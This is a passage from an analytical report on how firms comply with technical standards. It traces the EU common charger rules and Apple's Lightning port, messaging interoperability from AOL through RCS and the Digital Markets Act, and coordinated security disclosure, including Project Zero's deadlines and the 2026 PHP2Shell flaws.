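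In private, officials planned to go further and ask Apple to adopt the common port or, failing that, to put an adaptor in every box. Apple did neither. By 2016 the Commission was seeking a new agreement on USB-C, a newer plug that also works either way up, and Apple was refusing that too. Officials wrote in the European Commission's *Briefing Note* (2016), prepared for a meeting with one of Apple's vice presidents, that four meetings in 2015 had produced no result. They expected Apple to argue that adaptors were not an option because they affected the quality of its products, and planned to reply that Apple had shipped iPhones in China with an adaptor in the box.

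Apple had therefore complied in 2012 by selling an adaptor, and in 2016 it objected to giving one to every buyer. DIGITALEUROPE offered a better defence. It pointed out that the cable in the iPhone's box already fitted an ordinary USB charger, so owners could reuse the charger, although they could not use a cable made for another brand of phone.

### What the agreement achieved

The Commission hired a consultancy, RPA, to measure the results. Vencovsky, Fleet and colleagues (2014), in *Study on the Impact of the MoU on Harmonisation of Chargers*, estimated that compliant models made up 80 per cent of sales of data-enabled phones in 2011, 95 per cent in 2012 and 99 per cent in 2013. For all phones, including basic ones outside the agreement, the share rose from 66 to 93 per cent.

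These figures count iPhones as compliant because Apple sold an adaptor, but the vast majority of iPhone owners never bought one. If iPhones made up a fifth of data-enabled phones sold in 2013, roughly Apple's later share, only about 79 per cent of those phones took a Micro-USB cable without an adaptor.

The change was large among other makers. The number of charging solutions on the market fell from 30 to 3, and firms that had not signed also moved to Micro-USB. Some of the European shift would probably have happened without the memorandum. Phones in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States made the same shift, and Vencovsky and colleagues judged that the European agreement was at most a very minor cause there.

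The agreement did much less to reduce waste, because makers across the industry kept including chargers with new phones. Only 0.02 per cent of phones shipped in the EU from 2011 to 2013 came without one. Apple stopped including chargers with new iPhones in October 2020, and Samsung soon followed with some of its models. Leaving out the charger also saves the maker money.

The memorandum applied to new models from 2011, so the end of that year is a fair date for judging the firms. Apple complied in part, meeting the memorandum's wording but not providing the intended function. Samsung complied. The two firms together later had about half of the European market.

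### The failed agreement of 2018

The memorandum expired at the end of 2012, and its signatories extended it with letters of intent. Eight firms signed in 2013 and five in 2014, and Apple signed both times. Signing required little of Apple, since the adaptor already made it formally compliant.

After 2014 makers could choose any connector, and most chose USB-C. The USB Implementers Forum, an industry consortium, had published the USB-C specification in August 2014. RPA, now working for the industry, tracked the change in DIGITALEUROPE's *Study on the Common Charger 2.0* (2019). USB-C appeared on 3 per cent of new models from Samsung, Huawei, LG and Xiaomi in 2015, and on 68 per cent in 2019. By then all their models above €300 had it, and the cheapest phones were the last to change.

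In August 2019, five years after USB-C was published, Apple still used Lightning on every iPhone, so its phones are classed as having forked. Lightning is older than USB-C, so Apple did not design it as a rival, but it kept shipping an incompatible connector for the same purpose. Samsung complied in part, because some of its cheap phones still had Micro-USB.

In March 2018 phone makers offered the Commission a new agreement under which any new smartphone would be chargeable through USB-C within three years. But a cable with USB-C at the charger end and a "vendor-specific" connector at the phone end would satisfy this requirement. A USB-C to Lightning cable qualified, so Apple could have complied indefinitely without changing the iPhone.

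The Commission refused to endorse the agreement. Members of the European Parliament complained that under voluntary approaches "vetoes of strong market players influence the outcome". This report gives no verdict on the 2018 agreement because its terms already fitted what each firm was selling, so keeping to it would not show whether a firm was willing to change.

### The common charger directive

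The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compared a law with doing nothing. It projected that Micro-USB would disappear from phones by about 2024 in either case, and that proprietary connectors would keep about 22 per cent of the total without a law. According to TechCentral, the Commission denied that it was targeting Apple and said it had acted because a decade of talks had failed. However, the required port would change little for other phone makers.

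The European Union adopted *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022), the common charger directive, in November 2022. It applied to phones, tablets, headphones, cameras and eight other kinds of device from 28 December 2024, and to laptops from 28 April 2026. Any of these devices that charges by cable must have a working USB-C port. If it can charge at more than 15 watts, it must also support USB Power Delivery, a shared method of fast charging. A seller that offers a device with a charger must also offer it without one.

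| | 2009 memorandum | 2022 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Micro-USB | USB-C |
| Adaptor instead of the port | Counted as compliance | Does not count |
| Consequence of refusing | Complaints | Authorities can keep the product off the market |
| Apple's phones | Own connector, with an adaptor on sale | USB-C on new models from September 2023 |
| Other large makers | Nearly all moved to Micro-USB | Most had already moved to USB-C |

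Apple launched the iPhone 15, its first phone with USB-C, 15 months before the deadline and 14 years after signing the memorandum. It sells each model for several years, so it had to start early to have a full range of USB-C phones ready. When the deadline arrived, it stopped selling the iPhone 14 and the iPhone SE, its remaining Lightning phones, in the EU.

Apple might have switched eventually without a law. In 2021, analyst Ben Wood told IT Pro (*EU rules to make USB-C charging default for all mobile devices*) that MacBooks and iPads already supported USB-C and that Apple might be heading that way. But in October 2022 Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said the company had no choice but to comply. The law probably determined at least when Apple switched.

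The size of the penalty helps explain why this mandate worked much better than California's rules on privacy signals. Apple had a reason to keep Lightning because accessories for proprietary connectors sell at higher prices, but losing the right to sell iPhones in the EU would have cost it far more. Regulators could also spot violations easily, since a phone's port is visible. This case fits well with the theory's prediction that long stalls end when the payoffs change.

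### Compliance in 2026

The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) confirms that the rules now cover laptops. Many retailers now sell laptops only without a charger, according to News.at's *Laptop ohne Ladegerät* (2026), although the directive requires them only to offer that option. Bade's *EU-Richtlinie greift* (2026) describes exceptions for gaming laptops. Apple sells iPads in Europe without a charger (Adorno, *The Reason Why European iPads Don't Come With A Charger*, 2026).

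A shared port does not guarantee that every charger works. In a study of product categories that the directive does not yet cover, such as drones, smartwatches and virtual reality headsets, more than 60 per cent of owners had at least once had trouble using a charger other than the one supplied. One cause is that some products with a USB-C port do not fully follow the USB specifications. Buyers can see the port but not the electronics behind it, so partial compliance is harder to catch. From December 2028 a separate regulation will set rules for the chargers and cables themselves.

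USB-C has also spread where no law requires it. Eleven of the 17 drones in the same study had it by 2023. In October 2026 the British government decided against a mandate for Great Britain, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Common charger for electrical devices* (2024) gives the reasons. Of the 104 respondents to its consultation, 35 per cent thought regulation unnecessary because USB-C was already the industry default, and 86 per cent said that any British rules should match the EU's. Britain does not need a mandate partly because makers already build phones to meet the European one.

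### Does a mandate freeze innovation?

Apple objected in 2021 that requiring one type of connector "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it". DIGITALEUROPE had made the same argument in 2014, saying that connectors carry data, sound and video as well as power, and that makers have to keep improving them as phones do more.

This objection has some historical support. In August 2014 Vencovsky and colleagues assessed a possible law that would take effect in 2017. They assumed it would require Micro-USB for phones, because they could not yet judge the prospects of USB-C, which came out that month. Such a law could have kept European phones on the worse plug for years. Apple's Lightning plug worked either way up two years before USB-C did, and Apple could introduce it only because the adaptor clause let it depart from Micro-USB.

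The 2022 directive carried less risk because most makers had already chosen USB-C, but it makes USB-C harder to replace with a better plug. Each maker could switch from Micro-USB to USB-C one model at a time without asking permission, but could not do the same with a new plug on phones sold in the EU. Makers may add a second port, as Apple does with the magnetic charging port on its MacBooks, but a phone has little room for one.

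For the iPhone, however, the law probably brought faster data transfer sooner. Commission officials argued in 2016 that expensive phones had similar dimensions and performance whichever connector they used, and that USB-C was about as good as Lightning and sometimes better. Apple kept Lightning for 11 years. When it switched to USB-C, the iPhone 15 Pro could transfer data up to 20 times faster than its predecessor.

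The directive also lets the Commission change the required connector through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within two months. The Commission must consider how widely the market has accepted a new specification. It first used this authority in June 2023, before the rules applied, to update the directive's technical specifications. USB engineers have raised the maximum power of USB Power Delivery from 100 to 240 watts.

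These updates improved the same connector, so they are only modest evidence that the Commission would replace it in time. The Commission's first market review was due in December 2025 and came out six months late.

Makers can still add their own fast-charging methods, as long as USB Power Delivery keeps working in full. Huawei, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi released a shared alternative in 2021, and Huawei has sold a charger that supports both that method and USB Power Delivery.

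Firms agreed on a wireless charging standard without being required to. In 2020 Apple introduced MagSafe, a ring of magnets that holds a charger in the right place on the back of an iPhone. It then contributed the design to the Wireless Power Consortium, the industry group behind the Qi charging standard. The consortium built Qi version 2.0 around it, and international and European bodies have since adopted that version as formal standards, according to Genorma's *Wireless power transfer Qi Specification version 2.0*. Like Google with QUIC, Apple accepted a common standard that began as its own design.

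The EU is also moving towards a common rule for wireless charging. The directive told the Commission to request a harmonised standard by the end of 2024. According to Amirifar (2025), of CENELEC, the Commission made the request in February 2025 and CENELEC accepted it in March. The standard was still a draft in May 2026, according to *Wireless charging interface and communication protocol for radio equipment* (ISS, 2026), a notice from Serbia's standards institute. It will mostly refer to existing European standards. If the Commission makes it compulsory, Apple and its rivals will have less freedom to replace the common design than Apple had when it introduced MagSafe.

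## Messaging: two decades of promised interoperability

A chat app is useful only if the people its user wants to reach can receive the messages, so network effects are about as strong in messaging as in any product. Email users can write to each other even if different companies run their accounts, but most chat services have reached only their own customers. Since 1999, AOL, Google, Apple and Meta have each either promised to connect their services to others or faced a law requiring it.

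### AOL and the video condition

AOL, then the leading American internet provider, turned instant messaging into a mass product in the late 1990s. In July 1999 Microsoft launched MSN Messenger, whose users could message AOL's. CBS News' *AOL, Microsoft Square Off* describes how AOL blocked the messages, Microsoft released versions that got around the block, and AOL blocked those too. Within a week of the launch, Microsoft, Yahoo, AT&T and five other companies asked AOL to join them in an open standard. Microsoft's *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging* (1999) reproduces their letter. Some months later Microsoft stopped trying to connect, saying that AOL was now blocking it by exploiting a security flaw in AOL's own software, and that this put users at risk.

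AOL said it blocked rivals to protect its customers' privacy and security, and that it would support an IETF standard. At a hearing in July 2000, it suggested that a standard could be ready by July 2001, but it did little to help write one. According to the head of a rival messaging company, people in the IETF exchanged thousands of emails on the subject between August 1999 and October 2000, and AOL sent eight of them. AOL's one proposal was a general framework without a working protocol, and the IETF passed it over. In October 2000 the IETF suspended the effort because its participants could not agree.

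AOL was by then trying to merge with Time Warner, which owned cable networks, films and television channels. The merger needed approval from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, which concluded that AOL had more messaging users than all its rivals combined and had consistently resisted connecting to them. In January 2001 it approved the merger with a condition. AOL Time Warner could not offer new video features in its messengers over its own cable lines until it did one of three things:

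- put into use a standard for connecting messaging servers, written by the IETF or another widely recognised body;
- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days;
- show that circumstances had changed so much that the condition no longer served the public.

AOL used the third option. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) lifted the condition that summer, citing a fall in AOL's share of users from 75 per cent in March 2000 to 58.5 per cent in February 2003, while Microsoft and Yahoo grew. The FCC also changed its view of people running several messengers at once. In 2001 it had called this a nuisance and no substitute for connected services, but in 2003 it took it as a sign that customers were not locked in.

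Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein* pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors together. Most of the fall in AOL's share had also come before the FCC imposed the condition, since it was already down to 61.5 per cent in December 2000. *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* made the better argument about incentives. Microsoft and Yahoo already offered video chat, and connecting to AOL would have freed AOL to compete with them, so the condition gave them a reason not to connect.

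The condition also put little pressure on AOL. It left ordinary text messaging alone and withheld only a product that AOL was not yet selling, so AOL could wait. The only date available for judging AOL's progress toward interoperability is its own estimate of July 2001, and by then the effort had stalled. This judgment is tentative because AOL offered the date more as a forecast than a commitment, but two years later it still had not connected to its main rivals.

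Microsoft and Yahoo connected their messengers to each other in 2006. Each had about a fifth of the market in 2003, and Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that two networks of similar size both gain from connecting. AOL closed its messenger in 2017.

### Google Talk and XMPP

Volunteers had meanwhile built an open alternative called Jabber. The IETF published Jabber's protocol in October 2004 as XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol. Anyone can run an XMPP server, and servers pass messages to one another as email servers do, an arrangement called federation.

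Google launched its messenger, Google Talk, in 2005 and opened it to other XMPP servers on 17 January 2006. In *Open federation for Google Talk*, product manager Jazayeri (2006) compared the service to email and to phone calls between customers of different networks. Google told developers that any provider that supported the standard could connect without approval.

In October 2009, five years after the IETF published XMPP, Google was partly compliant with it. Its users could, by default, chat with people on thousands of other servers. But Google never encrypted the links between its servers and other servers, which XMPP had required since 2004, according to *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (fippo, 2015), a post for the foundation that looks after the protocol.

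Google was a borderline case of a dominant firm in messaging. It entered late and had far fewer users than AOL, Microsoft or Yahoo, and economic theory predicts that firms in that position will favor open connections. Within the XMPP network, though, it was large enough that its departure would cut many people off from most of their contacts.

Google's departure came in stages. In early 2013 it stopped its users from accepting invitations from outside servers, although they could still send their own. *Google Begins Blocking Third-Party Jabber Invites* (kxra) quotes the Free Software Foundation, which compared the block to Gmail refusing mail from other providers. Google's reason was spam. This was probably a real problem, because an open network also lets spammers connect, but it did not take long to fix. *Google reinstates federated instant messaging* (Reinish, 2013) reports that Google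 had installed a proper filter and removed the block by 18 April.

A month later Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained about Microsoft, which had just connected its users to Google's chat service without letting Google's users reach Microsoft's. GeekWire quotes Page calling this "really sad" and objecting to "people milking off one company for their own benefit". The same week Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Talk that could not exchange messages with other servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Google blamed new technical demands for the change. The EFF answered that Google could have published the new protocol and let others connect to it.

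Page had a point about one-way use, because a company that opens its network while a larger rival stays closed gives that rival access to its users and gets nothing back. But Google could have shut out Microsoft alone. It ended federation instead, which shut out the universities, small providers and hobbyists who had opened their servers to Google's users.

The old service kept running for four years. People on outside servers could see that a friend using Hangouts was online, but fippo found that messages to that friend disappeared. From May 2014 many servers refused to connect to Google because of the missing encryption. Google's *Updates in G Suite to streamline Hangouts and Gmail* (2017) set the final date for federation at 26 June 2017, more than eleven years after it began. The verdict for 2009 is unchanged, but from 2013 Google's conduct amounted to a fork.

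### RCS, eighteen years in the making

Over the same period, mobile operators were trying to replace SMS text messages with Rich Communication Services (RCS), which adds good-quality photos, group chats and read receipts. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, has published the specifications since 2008.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | First specification under the GSMA | |
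| November 2016 | Universal Profile, one version for all operators | 8 years 9 months |
| November 2023 | Apple announces support | 7 years |
| September 2024 | iOS 18 brings RCS to the iPhone | 10 months |
| March 2025 | Universal Profile 3.0 adds common encryption | 6 months |
| May 2026 | iOS 26.5 brings that encryption to the iPhone, in beta | 14 months |

The operators caused the first of these delays. When the GSMA took over the project, a Telecom Italia executive expected services that worked across networks in 2008 or 2009. GSMA's *RCS and joyn* admits that the specification went through four releases without producing a commercial service, until Europe's five largest operators promoted a simpler version in 2011. By then people were moving to WhatsApp, and Apple was about to introduce iMessage, its service for messages between Apple devices.

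Google revived RCS because Android had no equivalent of iMessage. In September 2015 it bought Jibe Mobile, which supplied RCS software to operators, according to CCS Insight's *Google Teams Up for RCS*. In February 2016 it agreed with the operators and the GSMA on a common profile. GSMA's *Universal Profile launch date announced* (2016) gave 17 November as the publication date of the first release. The American operator Sprint launched it first, and others were slow to follow. In 2019 Google began to run RCS for Android users on its own servers, without waiting for the operators.

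Google had partly complied by November 2021, five years after the Universal Profile came out. Its Messages app supported RCS almost everywhere, but Google did not turn it on by default for all users until 2023.

Apple had forked, offering iMessage between its own devices and falling back on SMS, a technology from the early 1990s, for everyone else. "Ignores" would also be a defensible verdict, since Apple gave Android users no alternative to RCS, but "forks" matches this report's verdict on its Lightning connector.

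The Universal Profile at first had no end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Google added its own in 2020 and 2021, using the protocol behind the Signal app. This private extension to the common standard worked only if both people used an app that supported it, such as Google Messages. Apple declined to adopt it and said it would work with the GSMA on a version for everyone, according to MDWiki's *Rich Communication Services*. Apple was slow to support RCS, but in this dispute it asked for the consensus process that Google had bypassed.

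The GSMA published the common version in March 2025, as part of Universal Profile 3.0. Apple said it had helped lead the work and would add support for it in "future software updates", but gave no date. Android Authority's *Texting between Android and iPhone could soon get a major security upgrade* (2025) found code for the encryption in test versions of iOS 26 that August, but none for other parts of the profile, such as group icons. The iPhone still followed version 2.4, according to heise's *RCS*, and lacked functions such as editing sent messages.

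The encryption arrived on 11 May 2026. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) says that it is on by default and that a lock icon marks protected chats. Sinclair, in *iOS 26.5 brings E2EE for RCS*, says that Apple and Google both contributed significantly to the profile. The encryption works only if the user's operator supports it and the person on Android has the latest version of Google Messages. The EFF adds that companies can probably still record who wrote to whom, and that cloud backups of messages may not be encrypted. Apple named no date, so the verdict on version 3.0 is not due until March 2030. Apple has moved much faster on this version than it did on the first profile.

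### What moved Apple

Apple's reason for resisting RCS is better documented than its reason for adopting it. Emails made public in Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple show senior Apple managers arguing against an Android version of iMessage. One wrote that it would remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their children Android phones. RCS could also weaken that obstacle, though less, because it improves chats with Android phones without putting iMessage on them.

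When Apple announced its change of course on 16 November 2023, it said only that RCS would work better than SMS. That had been true for years. Four outside pressures could explain the timing:

| Pressure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan to require RCS on new 5G phones | Could have blocked sales in a very large market | The link to Apple's decision rests on unnamed sources |
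| The EU's Digital Markets Act | Regulators were investigating iMessage, and Apple's announcement came on the last day for appeals against their first decisions | The act does not require RCS, and Apple went ahead after they left iMessage out |
| The US government's antitrust suit | It accuses Apple of making messages to Android phones worse, and the investigation began in 2019 | The government sued in March 2024, four months after the announcement |
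| Public complaints | Google ran an advertising campaign for RCS from August 2022 | That September Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told a man whose mother couldn't see his videos to buy her an iPhone |

The Chinese rule is the most likely cause because it carried the heaviest penalty, and a threat to sales finally made Apple change the iPhone's charging port. The writer John Gruber, who has good contacts at Apple, reported in 2024 that the rule was the cause, but no one at Apple has confirmed this. The European and American cases may have added to the pressure by making a concession on messaging useful to Apple's lawyers. The documents establish the timing of the change and Apple's motive for resisting it, but its cause remains an inference.

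### Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, requires some messaging services to connect with others. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates one service at a time. Under Article 7, a designated messaging service must connect free of charge to any other provider in the EU that makes a reasonable request. It must do so within three months and keep the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption.

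The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, in September 2023. From March 2024, Meta had to make text messages, pictures, voice messages, videos and files between two people interoperable on both services. The duty extended to group chats two years after designation and will extend to voice and video calls after four years, in September 2027.

In March 2024 Meta published the terms on which other services could connect to WhatsApp, but none had connected yet. WhatsApp announced its first two connections in November 2025, with BirdyChat and Haiket, both small, little-known services. European users have to opt in, and at launch the feature worked only on phones. Signal and Threema, which compete with WhatsApp on privacy, had said they did not want to connect.

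Meta had complied only in part by the legal deadline, because it had met the wording of the law but nobody could yet use the function. Some of the delay was outside its control, since Article 7 takes effect only when another provider asks for interoperability and then builds its side. This result should also be kept separate from the others. Partners connect through an interface that Meta designed, not a consensus standard, so the case shows only how a firm obeys a mandate.

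There may be little demand for interoperability. Most Europeans who want to reach a WhatsApp user already have WhatsApp, which is free. A connection to WhatsApp is a weak selling point for a small service because its customers' friends must first find the feature and switch it on. The FCC drew a similar inference in 2003 from people who used several messengers, but this practice also keeps the largest network indispensable, because people who drop it lose contacts.

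iMessage escaped the duty altogether. It had enough users to meet the act's numerical thresholds, but Apple argued that it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers, which the act also requires. Google and several European operators urged the Commission to designate it. In February 2024 the Commission accepted Apple's argument. The test fits app stores and search engines, which businesses depend on to find customers, better than a service that people mostly use to write to friends and family.

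### The security argument, and what MLS answers

AOL argued in 1999 that connecting to other services would endanger its customers. That argument is stronger now that most large messengers encrypt messages end to end. If two services use different encryption, a bridge between them has to decrypt each message and encrypt it again, and whoever runs the bridge can read everything. Even if both use the same encryption, each service must trust the other to say which key belongs to which person, because a false key would let an impostor receive the messages. Connecting also gives a second company a record of who is talking to whom, and gives spammers another way in.

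Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, argued in 2016 that a company that controls every copy of its app can upgrade everyone within weeks, while an open network moves at the pace of its slowest member. Google Talk supports his argument, although the slowest member there was also the largest. Operators of other servers had to choose between encrypted links and contact with Google's users.

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard the IETF published in July 2023, removes the need for a bridge by giving different companies' apps one method for agreeing on secret keys. Universal Profile 3.0 uses it to protect chats between iPhones and Android phones. MLS is designed to make changing keys efficient in large groups. If one member of a 1,000-person group needs to replace a key that a thief may have copied, the simplest method is for that member's phone to encrypt the new secret separately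 for each of the other 999. MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a branching tree, in which everyone below a branch point shares its key. The phone then needs to encrypt new secrets only for the branches that meet its own path to the top, which takes about ten encryptions when the tree is in good order.

MLS does not resolve the other objections. It assumes that a trusted service confirms who owns each key, and it does not filter spam or hide who is writing to whom from the servers that carry the messages. It also does not define a message format, so two apps could share keys and still fail to display each other's photos. An IETF group called More Instant Messaging Interoperability has been working since 2023 on a common format and on rules for passing messages between providers. WhatsApp's connections do not depend on either effort. Meta asks partners to use the Signal protocol, as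 WhatsApp does, or to show that their own encryption is as strong.

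## Security disclosure: a norm enforced by the threat of publication

A person who finds a security flaw in a company's software usually cannot fix it, because only the company, or vendor, can change the code and send users an update, called a patch. The vendor has reasons to delay, since engineers' time costs money, a hurried patch can break something else, and customers cannot see the flaw. If criminals find the flaw, customers bear most of the harm. Fixing flaws quickly is therefore a matter of conduct, like the safety rule in the video-calling example, and economic theory predicts poor voluntary compliance. But when Google's security researchers report flaws to large vendors, the vendors fix most of them within about three months, because the researchers will otherwise publish what they found.

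### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, with US government funding, after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet. It passed reports of flaws to vendors and at first published nothing until a patch was ready, which could take a very long time. Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure, posting every detail at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. The posts embarrassed vendors into acting, but attackers read them too.

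Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes later. The hard part is deciding who chooses the publication date. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Microsoft thought details should stay private until customers had a patch. In 2002 the researchers Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a common set of disclosure rules to the IETF, but withdrew it after participants objected that the subject was outside the IETF's remit.

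Formal standards came more than a decade after CERT/CC's deadline. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports from outsiders and announce fixes. ISO/IEC 30111, published in 2013, covers how the vendor should investigate and repair the flaw in between. Neither standard sets a time limit for repairs, so vendors and researchers who disagree about deadlines can both follow them.

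By February 2019, five years after ISO/IEC 29147 came out, Microsoft, Google and Apple all accepted vulnerability reports from outsiders and published security notices, so all three complied as far as outsiders can tell. They did both before the standard existed, so their compliance is weak evidence that it changed anything. Outsiders can't judge compliance with ISO/IEC 30111 because it governs work inside the company.

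In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google had followed coordinated disclosure for over a decade, letting vendors decide when flaws were made public. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

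*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides independent evidence that publication speeds up repairs. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, it estimates that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing its patch each day, disclosure would raise that to about 2.5 per cent and cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The study measured what happens after publication, whereas Project Zero relies on vendors acting beforehand to avoid it.

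### The dispute of January 2015

Google's Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 in October 2014, and the 90 days ran out on 11 January 2015. Microsoft planned to release the patch on 13 January, its regular monthly date, and asked Google to wait, but Google published the flaw on the 11th.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that Google's decision to publish two days early felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Microsoft argued that patches need testing on a vast range of computers, that business customers plan around a monthly schedule, and that publishing early put users at risk for no benefit. Google (2015) argued a month later that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers have often found a flaw in a prominent product before the defenders do. A deadline also has no force if vendors can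 get an extension whenever they ask.

Microsoft had the stronger argument about those two days, and Google largely conceded it in February, after also publishing unpatched flaws in Apple's software. Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that committed to a release date, and it stopped deadlines from falling on weekends or holidays, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes. But it didn't give vendors back the power to set the disclosure date.

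Google is also an interested party, because it gains when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier made this point about a later policy change. Project Zero says it gives Google's own products the same deadline.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

Vendors fix most of the flaws that Project Zero reports before its deadline. Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* gave the 2019 figure, and Security Magazine quoted 97.7 per cent at the start of 2020. By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that vendors had fixed or were expected to fix. It had published 95 of them without a patch, which means vendors met the deadline for 95.5 per cent.

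The grace period explains much of this. Since it began in February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, 35 of which Project Zero published without a patch. Vendors therefore met the 90-day deadline about 83 per cent of the time before the grace period and 85 per cent afterwards, hardly any improvement. Some vendors probably used the extra two weeks simply because they had them.

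Average speed did improve. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, put the average time to a fix at about 80 days in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. His figures by vendor cover flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors then fixed:

| Vendor | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Fixed later | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 69 |
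| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 4% | 2% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 109 |
| All vendors | 346 | 84% | 10% | 5% | 61 |

Microsoft used the grace period most, which Schoen suspects was because of its monthly schedule. The table leaves out 14 flaws that vendors declined to fix and 11 that were still open. Project Zero's researchers also choose their own targets, so a change in the averages may reflect what they looked at. Schoen adds that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than others because of the deadline. Such an effect would make the figures a poor guide to how vendors treat other reports, but it is what one would expect if the threat of publication works. Project Zero says that over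 seven years one vendor became 40 per cent faster at responding to reports about the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its updates.

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons, so refusing leads to earlier publication.

Google set the 90-day rule alone, so it does not belong in a count of how often firms follow consensus standards. Microsoft objected to how Google applied the rule but still met the deadline, including the grace period, for 95 per cent of the flaws it fixed.

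### A text file with no penalty

Researchers often struggle to find out whom to tell about a security flaw. RFC 9116, which the IETF published in April 2022, defines a small text file called security.txt that a website posts at a fixed address. The file gives a contact for reports and a date when the information expires. Writing one takes a few minutes.

*Security.txt Revisited* (Hilbig, Geras and colleagues, 2023) tracked the million most popular websites and found that adoption of the file remained low, especially among the less popular ones. Large companies including Google, Facebook and GitHub publish the file, but they already had staff to read vulnerability reports.

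Anyone can check whether a site has a security.txt file, just as anyone can check whether a vendor has released a patch. But no researcher sets a deadline for a site without the file, and a news story about a missing text file would attract little attention. Publishing a contact address can also create work, because it attracts worthless reports as well as useful ones. The Dutch government made the file compulsory for its own public bodies in 2023. This report does not yet judge whether any firm follows RFC 9116, the standard that defines the file, because it reaches its five-year date in April 2027.

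### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 per cent of websites. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles its security reports (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). In October 2026 the group released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server.

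A PHP developer had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the team worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure". The team is now changing its process to allow decisions by majority.

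The delay ended after two outside reports on 11 August 2026. Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The repair became the foundation's top priority, and the patches came out 71 days later. In 2024 no outside researcher had been waiting for a fix and nobody had shown that an attack was possible, so the faster repair in 2026 could be due to outside pressure, the greater danger, or both. The foundation also had more money and staff by 2026.

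The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release on 22 October. Their reference numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score, and Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working (Constantin 2026, *A structural failure*). The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo, the agreement to keep quiet until release (Gooding 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing.

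Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considered the discovery a model of cooperation and the final days a breakdown. By the end of the month, the feared wave of attacks had mostly not happened (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of attacks doesn't settle that question, because patching and shutting down sites would also have kept the number low.

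Katie Moussouris, who helped write the ISO disclosure standards, saw little new in the case apart from the AI. In *PHP2Shell* (2026) she compared it to a 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system. Many vendors released patches for that flaw together, and the details leaked about two weeks later. She expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because AI lets many people audit the same widely shared code.

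### Shorter deadlines

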